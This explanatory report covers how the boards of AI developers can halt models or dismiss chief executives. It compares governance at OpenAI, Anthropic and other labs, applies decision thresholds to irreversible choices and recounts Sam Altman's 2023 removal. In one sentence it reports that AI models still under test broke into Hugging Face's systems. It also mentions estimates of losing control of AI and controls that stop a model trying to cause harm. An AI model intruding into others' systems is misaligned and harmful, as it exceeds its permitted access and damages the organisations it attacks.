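# How the boards of AI developers can prepare for and make rare, irreversible safety decisions

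## What the boards of AI developers can decide

A board of directors is the group that holds legal authority over a company or nonprofit organisation. Directors act by vote, and no director can give orders alone. They appoint and can dismiss the chief executive, and they approve the largest decisions. Management, meaning the chief executive and the executives below, runs the organisation day to day. Most directors are outsiders with other jobs. They meet several times a year and learn most of what they know about the organisation from the managers they supervise.

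The board of a company that develops advanced AI can make two unusually important decisions. It can order a halt, which means stopping or withholding a model's release, use or training, temporarily or permanently. It can also remove the chief executive, as OpenAI's board did in November 2023, though he returned within five days.

Managers order most halts themselves, so the board's power to halt a model matters when directors want to stop and managers want to continue. People who disagree with the directors' order must then carry it out, and if the chief executive refuses, the directors' last resort is to appoint a new one. A board that cannot remove its chief executive can therefore halt a model only while the chief executive complies. How effective these powers are depends on who elects the directors, which varies considerably between developers.

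### OpenAI

OpenAI has two main boards, one for the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, and one for OpenAI Group PBC, the company that builds and sells the models. The Foundation controls the company. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. This arrangement dates from a restructuring in October 2025, which the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed in return for 20 concessions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of lawyers and campaigners critical of the restructuring, reviewed each concession.

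The nonprofit holds a special class of shares, Class N, which gives it the sole power to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove them. The company's board appoints and dismisses its chief executive, Sam Altman. If the company's directors wanted to keep him, the nonprofit's board would first have to replace enough of them to dismiss him. The concessions also protect the nonprofit's power over the directors. The company needs the nonprofit's written approval before it creates other shares that vote for directors, and the nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before it consents to any cut in its Class N rights. OpenAI is reportedly planning to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner, and Not For Private Gain wants the company to confirm that the nonprofit will keep its powers after the sale.

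The power to halt belongs to a safety committee, a board committee to which the directors have delegated safety decisions. In *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), OpenAI made its Safety and Security Committee an independent board committee led by Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University. The committee and the full board were together given authority to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Since the restructuring, it has been a committee of the nonprofit's board alone. It can require the company to reduce risks, including by halting a model's release, and under the agreements it has a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. When the company's own directors decide such matters, they may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits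 all of humanity, and not shareholders' financial interests.

The scope of the right of approval is unclear. OpenAI has published neither the contract nor the resolution in which the nonprofit's board set out the committee's authority, and it has not explained what it counts as a "safety and security" matter. The power described in the agreements concerns releases. A full halt would also cover training runs and models that only the company's own staff use, and outsiders cannot tell whether the committee could order one. This gap matters because the models that broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, in July 2026 were still being tested.

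The best evidence that the committee uses its power is Kolter's testimony in May 2026, in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Altman. He said that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models" and that its requests for more data had held up releases on many other occasions. He reported no pushback from the company. Not For Private Gain accepts this as compliance with the agreement, though nobody has disclosed which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. It is also easier for the committee to delay a release when management accepts the delay than to impose a halt that management opposes.

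With few exceptions, the same people sit on the boards of OpenAI's nonprofit and its company. Altman is the only director from management. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI added David Vélez, CEO of the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, CEO of the bank BNY. Both men joined both boards, and their banks are OpenAI customers. Kolter was then the only director who served on the nonprofit's board alone. This much overlap weakens the nonprofit's control, because if the directors refused to act as the company's board, they would have to overrule themselves as the nonprofit's board. The attorneys general had foreseen some of this problem and required a second nonprofit-only director within a year of the restructuring. They also required yearly training for directors who serve on both boards, covering the duties they owe to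 each.

Paul Christiano's appointment in September 2026 filled that gap. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on aligning advanced AI with human interests. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he joined the nonprofit's board and its safety committee, and attends the company's board as a non-voting observer. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will recuse himself from OpenAI matters and from all model evaluations. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that neither OpenAI nor the wider industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and described the figures as subjective beliefs rather than the output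 of a model.

Even with one more expert director, the committee might still be unable to find things out for itself. Its members are all part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign, as of September 2026, that the nonprofit employed anyone to help them oversee the company. The agreements do oblige the company to supply the people and resources that the nonprofit reasonably needs. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". A part-time committee without its own staff can refuse a release based on evidence from managers, but it would have more trouble noticing a danger that managers had missed or played down.

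### Anthropic

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation with a single board. It has a separate Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. Under the design that Anthropic announced in 2023, the trustees hold a class of shares that lets them elect a growing number of the directors, up to a majority. A large enough supermajority of the other shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

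The board has the power to dismiss the chief executive, so the trustees influence that decision through the directors they have chosen. On halts, the trustees have a right to be informed and to give their views. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined the version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in force from May 2025. Under that version, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer were to "make the ultimate determination" on whether a model could go ahead. The board approved the policy itself and received reports on each model's capabilities and safeguards. The trust received the same reports, and Anthropic consulted it on changes to the policy. Neither had to approve a release in advance. Anthropic replaced that version in February 2026, dropping its promise to pause unilaterally and publishing a long explanation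 of why.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

At the other large American developers, one owner or a few can outvote everyone else. Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and has no board that could resist its parent. Alphabet can replace the head of Google DeepMind, like the head of any other division, without a vote by any outside director. Alphabet's own board answers to its shareholders, and the founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold about half of the shareholder votes.

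Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder, is both its chairman and its chief executive, and he holds a majority of the votes through shares that carry ten votes each. Since February 2026, xAI has belonged to SpaceX, which Elon Musk founded, runs and controls through his voting shares. Directors at either company could in principle dismiss the chief executive, but he could then use his votes as a shareholder to replace them with directors who would reinstate him. Everyone in the boardroom knows this, so a threat to dismiss him would not be credible. The directors can still ask questions, record their objections in the minutes or resign in public.

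At these companies, then, the founder or the parent company decides whether to halt, or leaves that decision to managers. Their published policies add little to this. Google DeepMind's policy used to name three internal councils that reviewed safety decisions, but the 2025 revision replaced the names with an "appropriate governance function". Under xAI's policy, the company "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if it judges a risk material and unjustifiable. Meta commits more plainly to stop development if its safeguards fail, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so the rule could stop applying to Meta's model if a rival had an equally dangerous one.

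### What the safety frameworks give boards to do

These policies, called safety frameworks, are published by developers and state which model capabilities require which safeguards. Stelling and her co-authors at the nonprofit SaferAI assessed the frameworks that twelve companies had published after a 2024 summit in Seoul. They first published their assessment in December 2025 and later revised it.

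They scored each framework against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups, which cover how a developer identifies risks, analyses them, treats them and governs the whole process. A framework could score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion, where 0 means it contains nothing relevant and 50% means a structured approach with important gaps. Vague wording such as "may consider" lowered the score. One researcher initially scored the governance criteria and another scored the rest, then two more checked all the scores for consistency. Overall scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for the Canadian developer Cohere, with a median of 18%.

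Board oversight had two criteria: whether the board has a committee that oversees all decisions involving risk, and whether a body outside the board also provides oversight. For the board committee, OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver scored 90%, Anthropic scored 25%, and the other nine companies scored 10% or zero. For outside oversight, Anthropic scored 75% because of its trust, Google DeepMind scored 10%, and the other ten scored zero. The table lists these scores beside the powers described above.

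| Developer | Who can remove its head | Who decides on a release, by the framework assessed | Board committee, scored by Stelling and colleagues | Outside body, same source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The company's board, whose directors the nonprofit can replace | Company leadership; the board may reverse it | 90% | 0% |
| Anthropic | The board, part of which the trust elects | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | 25% | 75% |
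| Google DeepMind | Alphabet | An unnamed "governance function" | 0% | 10% |
| Meta | The board on paper, Zuckerberg's votes in fact | A leadership team | 0% | 0% |
| xAI | SpaceX, which Musk controls | Unclear | 0% | 0% |

A high mark here shows little more than that a written provision exists. Stelling and colleagues read only the frameworks, and they scored whether a commitment was present, not how good the process behind it was. OpenAI earned its 90% with a short passage that lets the safety committee demand reports and the board reverse management's decisions. The passage dates from April 2025, before the restructuring, and the score does not reflect the doubts about the committee's staff and information. The score can also understate oversight, because a company with a vigilant board would score nothing if its framework never mentioned board oversight. Board oversight makes up only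 a twentieth of the overall mark, so Meta could come fourth of the twelve with no score for it.

In the governance scores, ten of the twelve developers got at least 50% for having a procedure for deciding whether a model goes ahead. Nine got 10% or less for a board committee, and seven had nothing on internal audit. Most developers have therefore written down how managers reach a decision but not who could overrule them.

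OpenAI has since also issued the *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union. Under the framework, the company does not deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels unless it adds safeguards that sufficiently reduce them. The safety committee sees material changes to the framework "for oversight" but has no stated right to reject them. For European purposes, the board of the subsidiary OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible for oversight.

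The most useful thing a framework can give a director is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The argument may be that the model cannot do serious harm, that controls would stop it if it tried, or that it is unlikely to try. Each argument can fail differently, so a board that knows which one it is relying on knows what evidence should make it reconsider. OpenAI comes close to this by committing to record why it accepts a model's risks and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate those reasons.

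### The White House commitments

The US government has recently asked for some of the structure that most frameworks lack. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord that provides for independent audits, and Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). The accord had no dates until December, when Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed a timetable with the administration's AI task force. Under its terms, reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum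 internal standards for those controls, and to "aim to hold" a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance.

The auditor may be the most valuable item for a board because it could give directors a source of facts other than management. That depends on whether the auditor reports to the directors or to the executives who hired it, which the published terms do not specify. As Stan noted, the auditors also have no deadline for finishing their work. The board committee will review compliance but has no stated power to halt anything. At Meta and SpaceX, the committee's independence will also be limited because its members will keep their seats only as long as the controlling shareholder wants them there.

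## Irreversible decisions and how sure a board must be

Directors who have the power to halt a model or dismiss a chief executive will rarely be certain that they should. How sure they need to be depends on how much harm would result from acting when they shouldn't or failing to act when they should, and on whether they could undo the mistake.

### What makes a decision irreversible

A board's decision is irreversible if the directors cannot undo its main consequences at a cost they could bear, even if they can revoke the act itself. This definition draws on *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, in which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008) suggested that reversibility is a matter of degree, and that the useful question is how much it would cost to restore the earlier state. In a stricter sense every decision is irreversible, because time runs only forwards. In Sunstein's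 example, a couple who go to Greece one July can never spend that July in any other way.

*The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation* (Fisher and Krutilla, 1983) uses the geysers of Yellowstone National Park to illustrate the difference between reversing an act and reversing its consequences. Congress can protect the geysers today and repeal the law later if the country needs the energy beneath them. If it allows power stations instead, they will eventually drain the pressure that drives the geysers, and no later law can restore it.

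Dismissing a chief executive resembles the power stations example more than it seems to. A board can reappoint the person with one vote, as OpenAI's did within five days in 2023, but that does not bring back employees who have left, directors who have resigned or the trust of investors. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, added that outsiders sometimes cannot know whether a repair was good enough, and trust is a clear example.

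How a company releases a model largely determines whether it can reverse the release. A model's weights are the numbers that it learned in training, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. Once the public can download the weights, nobody can recall every copy, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out. OpenAI accepted in its *gpt-oss model card*, which describes models with downloadable weights, that after release it could not revoke access or add safeguards. A developer that keeps the weights and runs the model on its own computers can still monitor use, limit it, cut off particular users, update the safeguards or discontinue the model, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026).

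Anthropic withdrew two hosted models in June 2026 to comply with a US government directive meant to stop foreign nationals from using them, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). The government then lifted the restrictions, and access began to return on 1 July, less than three weeks after the withdrawal (Stanciuc, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, 2026). The government forced this halt, but a board could order and reverse one in the same way. Withdrawing a hosted model only prevents further harm, and can't undo the theft of a hospital's records if the model has already helped someone break into its computers.

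Doing nothing can also be irreversible. If managers plan to publish a model's weights on Friday and the directors have not decided by then, managers will publish them, and the release cannot be undone. Sunstein (2008) observed that environmental regulators usually face "irreversibilities, not irreversibility". Money spent on cutting emissions cannot be recovered, but greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for centuries. Likewise, a developer that halts may lose customers and researchers it cannot win back, or let a less careful rival take the lead. A rule that directors should always avoid the irreversible option would therefore not help them when every option is irreversible.

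### How likely the harm must be

Directors can compare the two risks with a short calculation. Let *p* be the probability that a model causes serious harm if it stays in use, and *L* the loss if that happens. Let *C* be the loss caused by a halt, and *e* the share of the risk that the halt removes. This share is 1 if a halt would prevent the harm completely, but it may be close to 0 if rivals offer equally dangerous models.

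Without a halt, the expected loss (the size of the loss multiplied by its probability) is *pL*. With a halt, the company pays *C* for certain and the remaining risk still carries an expected loss of (1 − *e*)*pL*. The halt is the cheaper choice when *C* + (1 − *e*)*pL* is less than *pL*, which simplifies to:

*p* > *C*/(*eL*)

Weather forecasters and doctors use similar rules. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, uses the simplest version, in which protection always succeeds and the threshold is *C*/*L*. He takes one-tenth as a typical ratio for people who use weather warnings, so they should protect themselves once the chance of bad weather passes one in ten, even though it will probably not come. The medical version in *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) sets the threshold at the treatment's harm divided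 by the product of its effectiveness and the severity of the disease. The formula can also give extra weight to the treatment's harms for patients who fear them more than the disease.

Suppose a halt would cost $2 billion. The table shows how probable the harm must be to justify the halt, for three sizes of loss and two values of *e*.

| Loss if the harm occurs | Threshold if a halt removes 80% of the risk | Threshold if a halt removes 20% |
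|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | 12.5% | 50% |
| $100 billion | 2.5% | 10% |
| $1 trillion | 0.25% | 1% |

In most of these cases the directors should halt the model even if they believe it will probably do no serious harm. If they wait until serious harm is more likely than not, they will usually have waited too long. The same calculation applies to dismissing a chief executive, where *C* is the disruption and *L* is the damage he or she might do by staying.

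The probability at which a director would halt depends heavily on *L*. One reason directors may disagree about *L* is that they count different people's losses. Shareholders cannot lose more than the company is worth, so a director who considers only them might put *L* at $20 billion and require a probability of 12.5% before halting. A colleague who also counts the harm to outsiders might put *L* at $1 trillion and halt at 0.25%. At OpenAI, directors may consider only the company's mission when they decide on safety, which should favour counting the harm to outsiders.

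The board must also decide how to value a catastrophe. If *L* includes the deaths of millions of people, the threshold falls so low that the board could hardly release anything. Directors who count losses on that scale from a release must also count them from a halt. If a halt would help a more reckless developer, *C* rises and *e* falls, which raises the threshold. *p* must also refer to the developer's own model. Christiano's estimate of a 4% risk of losing control of AI within a year could not serve as *p*, because it covers the whole industry.

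The formula also treats a small chance of ruin as equivalent to a moderate, certain loss with the same average, which suits people who make the same choice many times. Stephenson simulated a month of daily warnings about a hazard, such as frost, that occurred on average once in 30 days. His forecasting system had to give false alarms on 8% of the days without frost to minimize the average loss, but on 23% to limit the worst monthly losses. A company that could not survive one very large loss likewise has a reason to halt somewhat below the calculated threshold.

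### When it is worth paying to wait

The discussion so far has assumed that directors must choose at once, but often they can wait for more facts. In 1974, Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and separate work by Henry showed why waiting can have value in itself. Arrow and Fisher considered whether to cut down a redwood forest whose future benefits nobody yet knew. Preserving the forest now leaves both choices open, while felling it rules out preserving it later. Economists call the gain from keeping the choice open quasi-option value, which the OECD's *Quasi-option value* defines as the expected value of waiting minus the expected value of the better choice available now.

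A board faces the same kind of problem when it decides whether to publish a model's weights. Suppose the model has a 90% chance of being safe, in which case publishing now brings a gain of $10 billion, and a 10% chance of being dangerous, in which case publishing now brings a net loss of $50 billion. The expected value of publishing now is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50, or $4 billion. Never publishing has a value of zero, so if those were the only two options, the board should publish.

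Now suppose that a three-month test would show for certain whether the model is dangerous, and that the delay would reduce the gain from a safe model to $8 billion. If the board waits, it will publish only a safe model. The expected value is 0.9 × 8, or $7.2 billion. The quasi-option value is the difference of $3.2 billion, and the board should be willing to pay up to that much for the test. The result changes if one assumption changes:

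| Situation | Act now | Wait three months |
|---|---|---|
| Published weights, and the test finds every dangerous model | $4 billion | $7.2 billion |
| Published weights, and the test finds half of them | $4 billion | $4.7 billion |
| Published weights, and no test | $4 billion | $2.2 billion |
| Hosted model, which the company can withdraw after a loss of $5 billion | $8.5 billion | $7.2 billion |

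Waiting only makes the gain smaller if the board learns nothing new. In this example, the test must find at least 36% of dangerous models to justify the delay. The board should still release the hosted model immediately, even though it is as likely to be dangerous as the published one, because the board can limit the loss by withdrawing it.

Waiting can also do harm. When a model is already in use, people remain exposed to it while the board waits for more evidence. The OECD describes the same difficulty with climate change, where warming continues while governments study it. In such cases, a board keeps its choices open by taking an interim measure, such as a short pause, while it gathers facts. Pauker and Kassirer, in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), derived two thresholds for the probability of disease. Doctors should neither test nor treat below the lower threshold,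 treat without testing above the upper one, and test only in between. A board could likewise order a pause when the probability of harm is in a middle range, provided that someone will use the pause to gather evidence.

A limited trial may teach a board more than a delay. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models companies deciding whether to adopt AI. Those that wait see how the technology develops, but only those that run a pilot learn how it works in their own organisation. A developer can do something similar by giving access to researchers first and widening it in stages, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes, although publishing the weights is still irreversible. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* also repeats a warning from earlier research that a trial preserves a choice only if the company has a credible right to stop, its loss is limited if things go badly,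 and it still has a real decision to make afterwards. A board that has already promised customers a launch date may meet none of these conditions.

There is little evidence on how large quasi-option value is in practice. OECD cites a study of forests in Costa Rica, in which quasi-option value mattered considerably less than ordinary questions such as how much the forest was worth to the rest of the world. OECD also cites a survey about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, in which the 158 respondents valued the chance to learn more first at over 75% of what they would pay for the improvement. Neither case resembles a decision about AI, but the Costa Rican result suggests that directors should work on *C* and *L* before they refine their estimate of what waiting is worth.

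### Why directors cannot learn from experience

All these calculations need a value for *p*, and directors have little chance to become good at estimating it. A weather forecaster who gives a 10% chance of frost learns the next morning whether it came. After several hundred such forecasts, she can check her calibration by seeing whether frost followed about a tenth of them, and adjust if it didn't.

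A director may face one such decision in a career, and may learn little from the outcome about whether it was right. If the board halts a model, nobody finds out what the model would have done. If the board lets it continue and nothing goes wrong, the model may have been safe or the company may have been lucky. Directors who dismiss a company's leader also never see how the company would have fared under that person.

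A long run of good results is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Suppose a developer has released 20 models without a disaster. Even if each release had carried a 14% risk of disaster, the developer would have had about a one in twenty chance of that record. It would need about 300 safe releases to rule out a 1% risk with the same confidence. These figures assume that every release carries the same risk. Stephenson makes that assumption for weather, but considers it reasonable only over short periods such as a season. New AI models are more capable than old ones, so a record of safe releases is a poor guide to the next release.

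Directors therefore lack a base rate, meaning the frequency with which comparable cases have ended in harm, and this affects how they should read new evidence. Suppose a board will halt a model if there is a 2.5% probability that it is dangerous, and a safety test gives a worrying result. If one model in 100 is dangerous, Stephenson's formulas imply that the result justifies a halt once it is about 2.5 times as likely to come from a dangerous model as from a safe one. If only one in 1,000 is dangerous, it must be about 26 times as likely. Two directors who agree about the test could still disagree about whether to halt, with no record of past cases to settle the question.

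Directors can practise forecasting on smaller questions, such as whether a model will pass a certain test by a certain date, and keep score. That would at least show whether a director is habitually overconfident. It is much less clear whether skill at such questions carries over to forecasting a catastrophe that has never happened.

### Whether the numbers are worth having

If directors cannot estimate *p* well and disagree about *L* by a factor of 50, a threshold of 2.5% may look far more exact than it is. A board might trust the threshold because it came from a formula, even though all the inputs were guesses.

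Doctors face this problem too. *Support of personalized medicine through risk-stratified treatment recommendations* argues that guideline writers should set thresholds despite uncertainty, because doctors must either treat a patient or not. It describes a proposal under which doctors would recommend treatment above an upper threshold and advise against it below a lower one. Between the two, the decision would depend on the patient's preferences and on uncertain evidence.

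A board can do the same by using the lowest and highest figures for *L* that its members are willing to defend. For the $2 billion halt that removes 80% of the risk, the thresholds run from 0.25% to 12.5%. If every director puts *p* above 12.5%, they should all vote to halt, even if they disagree about *L*. If they all put *p* near 5%, the halt is worthwhile only if the loss would exceed about $50 billion. The directors can then spend their time on whether the harm would be a crisis for one company or a disaster for many people, which matters much more than whether *p* is 4% or 6%.

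Some directors will refuse to put a price on deaths. Sunstein (2008) took a similar objection seriously, arguing that some losses differ in kind from money and that no single scale captures them. Such a director can still run the calculation backwards. If she lets the model continue at a 5% risk, she is treating the possible harm as no worse than a loss of $50 billion, and she can ask herself whether she believes that. The calculation offers less protection against a director who has already made up his mind and chooses figures to match, because his colleagues have no record of similar cases to correct him with.

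## The removal and return of Sam Altman in November 2023

On 16 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors signed a document dismissing Sam Altman as chief executive. Within five days he had his job back, and three of the four had agreed to leave the board.

Much of what outsiders know about those days comes from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018. Musk accused Altman and others of turning a charity into a business, and most of the people involved testified under oath. In May 2026 a jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted its verdict, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The court therefore never decided whether Altman had misled his board.

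The witnesses were describing events from about two years earlier, and most had something at stake. Altman was a defendant. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss him, still owned OpenAI shares worth about $7 billion, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley had lost their board seats. Text messages from the time are better evidence of what each person wanted, although lawyers chose which ones to show.

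### The case against Altman

In 2023, a single nonprofit board controlled OpenAI and its for-profit arm. Altman sat on it with Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Sutskever, its chief scientist. The other three directors, who did not work for the company, were Toner, an AI policy researcher; McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was not a director.

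Murati had put her complaints in writing in September 2022, in a document she apparently gave to Altman. She wrote that "constant panic" about projects and people was causing "chaos and churn". *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026) reports that she also asked him to bring his concerns to her directly, so she would not hear them from others. She later testified that Altman would tell one person one thing and another person the opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

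Sutskever had come to believe that Altman should be removed. In his deposition of 1 October 2025 (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*), he said that he had considered the idea for at least a year but had thought it unfeasible. He was waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", and a series of departures created that majority. Toner testified that the dismissal began when Sutskever contacted her to express serious concerns, according to The Verge's live blog of the trial, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026).

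The outside directors already had their own complaints. Toner learned from screenshots on Twitter that OpenAI had released ChatGPT. In deposition excerpts published in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026), she said that Altman, supposedly a director with no financial interest in the company, owned OpenAI's startup fund, and that the board had found this out only by asking. In April 2023 Altman had suggested that D'Angelo leave the board because of a conflict of interest. The conflict did not meet the standard the directors had agreed on, and Toner suspected that Altman and Brockman wanted D'Angelo gone because he had begun to supervise the company more actively.

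The board was also deadlocked over adding an AI safety expert. It had considered several, including Paul Christiano. Toner said Altman had stalled and mostly proposed people with a background in commercial startups.

A lawyer read McCauley a list of six incidents, and she agreed that each had contributed to the decision:

- Altman had delayed the appointment of a safety expert to the board.
- He had said that OpenAI's internal safety board had approved three enhancements to the model GPT-4.
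- He had not disclosed a test of GPT-4 in India that went ahead without a safety review.
- He had not told the directors about ChatGPT before its release.
- He had claimed that McCauley thought Toner should obviously leave the board.
- He had said that OpenAI's legal department did not think GPT-4 Turbo, a later model, needed a safety review.

These incidents concerned whether the directors could rely on Altman for information, and none showed that a model was about to cause a disaster. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that McCauley testified to "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Directors who depend on a chief executive for information cannot supervise the company if he misleads them.

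### The 52-page memo

After Sutskever described his concerns to the three outside directors, one or all of them asked him for supporting screenshots. He thought the request most likely came from D'Angelo. Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo, which opened by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He also wrote a memo criticising Brockman.

Sutskever told the lawyers that "most or all" of the screenshots in the Altman memo had come from Murati. She had also told him some of the memo's allegations, including that Y Combinator, a startup investor that Altman used to run, had pushed him out for similar behaviour. Murati had told Sutskever this after a conversation with Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive, but Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. Sutskever also wrote, again on Murati's word, that the payments company Stripe had in effect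 fired Brockman. When a lawyer asked why he had not checked this with Brockman, he said it had not occurred to him.

The allegation about GPT-4 Turbo mattered more because it concerned safety. According to the memo, Altman had misrepresented the opinion of Jason Kwon, a senior company lawyer, on whether the model needed review by the internal safety board. Sutskever did not speak to Kwon. At his deposition, he still did not know whether the model had been reviewed, or whether Altman had wanted it to be. "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it," he said. His view of Altman had not changed, but he had learned that second-hand knowledge should be "an invitation for further investigation".

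In the memo, Sutskever invited the directors to investigate by suggesting people they could speak to, including the researchers Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder. He did not know whether anyone had followed up, and he recalled no discussion among the directors about interviewing the people he had named.

Murati has since supported the GPT-4 Turbo allegation under oath, testifying that Altman had falsely described the legal department's position (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). Her sworn testimony carries more weight than a screenshot, but she also made the original allegation, so the directors in 2023 would still have needed to hear from Kwon.

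The directors' case rested on more than the memo. They knew firsthand that Altman had not told them about ChatGPT and that the search for a safety expert had stalled. McCauley knew that she had never said Toner should leave. Without what Murati provided, the directors would still have had good reason to doubt Altman's candour with them, but much less evidence of how he treated his executives.

### What the directors checked, and why they acted in secret

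Toner testified that the directors had not let Altman or Brockman give their side or looked at either man's personnel file, according to Field and Lopatto's (2026) summary. She said they also had not sought input from investors or customers, including Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI and supplied its computing power. They did speak to Murati and take legal advice. Sutskever told the court that this advice "wasn't very good", according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*.

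They kept the discussions secret mainly because they feared Altman's response. Sutskever withheld the memo from Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, he "would just find a way to make them disappear". He sent it to the outside directors as a disappearing email because he worried it might leak. The fear of Altman's response was reasonable, since four votes were the smallest possible majority on a board of six, and Altman had to win back only one of the four directors to keep his job.

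Sutskever and Toner planned Altman's removal together, although Sutskever might have seemed the easiest director to win back. Weeks earlier, he had discussed Toner's departure from the board with Altman and at one point supported it. In October 2023 she had published an article that criticised OpenAI and, as he remembered it, praised its competitor Anthropic. He considered this close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director.

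Secrecy made the evidence harder to check because the potential witnesses worked under Altman, and any of them might have warned him. This is a better reason for not interviewing them than for not hearing from Altman himself. Once the four directors had agreed to act, they could have called a meeting, put the allegations to him and voted that afternoon.

Sutskever now thinks the process was rushed, "because the board was inexperienced" in "board matters". He had thought about removing Altman for a year, but the directors' secret discussions lasted only weeks, according to Farrow and Marantz's investigation for the New Yorker, *Sam Altman May Control Our Future* (2026). He had not often spoken to Toner or McCauley in 2023 before those discussions. The four directors therefore had little experience of making difficult decisions together, and the other three were relying on a colleague who had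 made up his mind long before.

### The dismissal and the choice of Murati

The document the four directors signed on Thursday 16 November also named Murati interim chief executive. Altman spent that day at an international economic conference in San Francisco. *Sam Altman's ouster at OpenAI exposes growing rift in AI industry* (De Vynck, Tiku and Verma, 2023) reports that he joined a video call at noon on Friday and found himself facing the board. The board then announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with it, and gave no examples.

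After firing Altman, the directors pressed him in a tense call to acknowledge a pattern of deception, according to a passage by Farrow and Marantz quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*. By then it was too late to use his answers to decide whether to dismiss him, and he had little reason to make concessions to them.

Murati must have looked like a safe choice for interim CEO. She knew the company, the staff knew her, and she shared many of the directors' concerns. But she was also the main source for the memo, and only a small circle knew this. Toner testified that Murati did not want to serve unless the board could "legitimize" its decision, while Toner thought that only Murati's own support could do that. Toner said Murati was "totally uninterested" in telling her team that her evidence had helped to persuade the board. According to Toner, Murati was waiting to see which side would prevail and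 did not realize that her own position would decide it.

The staff therefore heard that the directors had removed a successful leader and would not explain why, and the executive who could have vouched for the directors' reasons kept quiet. Meanwhile, McCauley and other directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup".

### How the decision came apart

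**Saturday 18 November.** The board discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic, a competitor that former OpenAI employees had founded. Sutskever remembered Toner telling the other directors about the proposal on a call, but he did not know whether she or Anthropic had contacted the other first. The directors then had a second call with Anthropic's leaders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei. Anthropic's leaders were excited by the idea, which would have put them in charge of OpenAI, but raised practical obstacles, and the talks soon ended. Sutskever thought the calls took place on Saturday, or possibly Sunday.

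He was "very unhappy" about the proposal but remembered the other directors as much more supportive, Toner most of all. She told the court that a merger was "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options". It would have given OpenAI a new chief executive and experienced researchers when it risked losing its own. The proposal also made the directors look worse to employees who already suspected their motives.

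After the dismissal, OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever remembered Toner replying that it would be consistent with the mission. He could imagine extreme circumstances in which he would agree with her, but in November 2023 his answer was "definitely 'No'".

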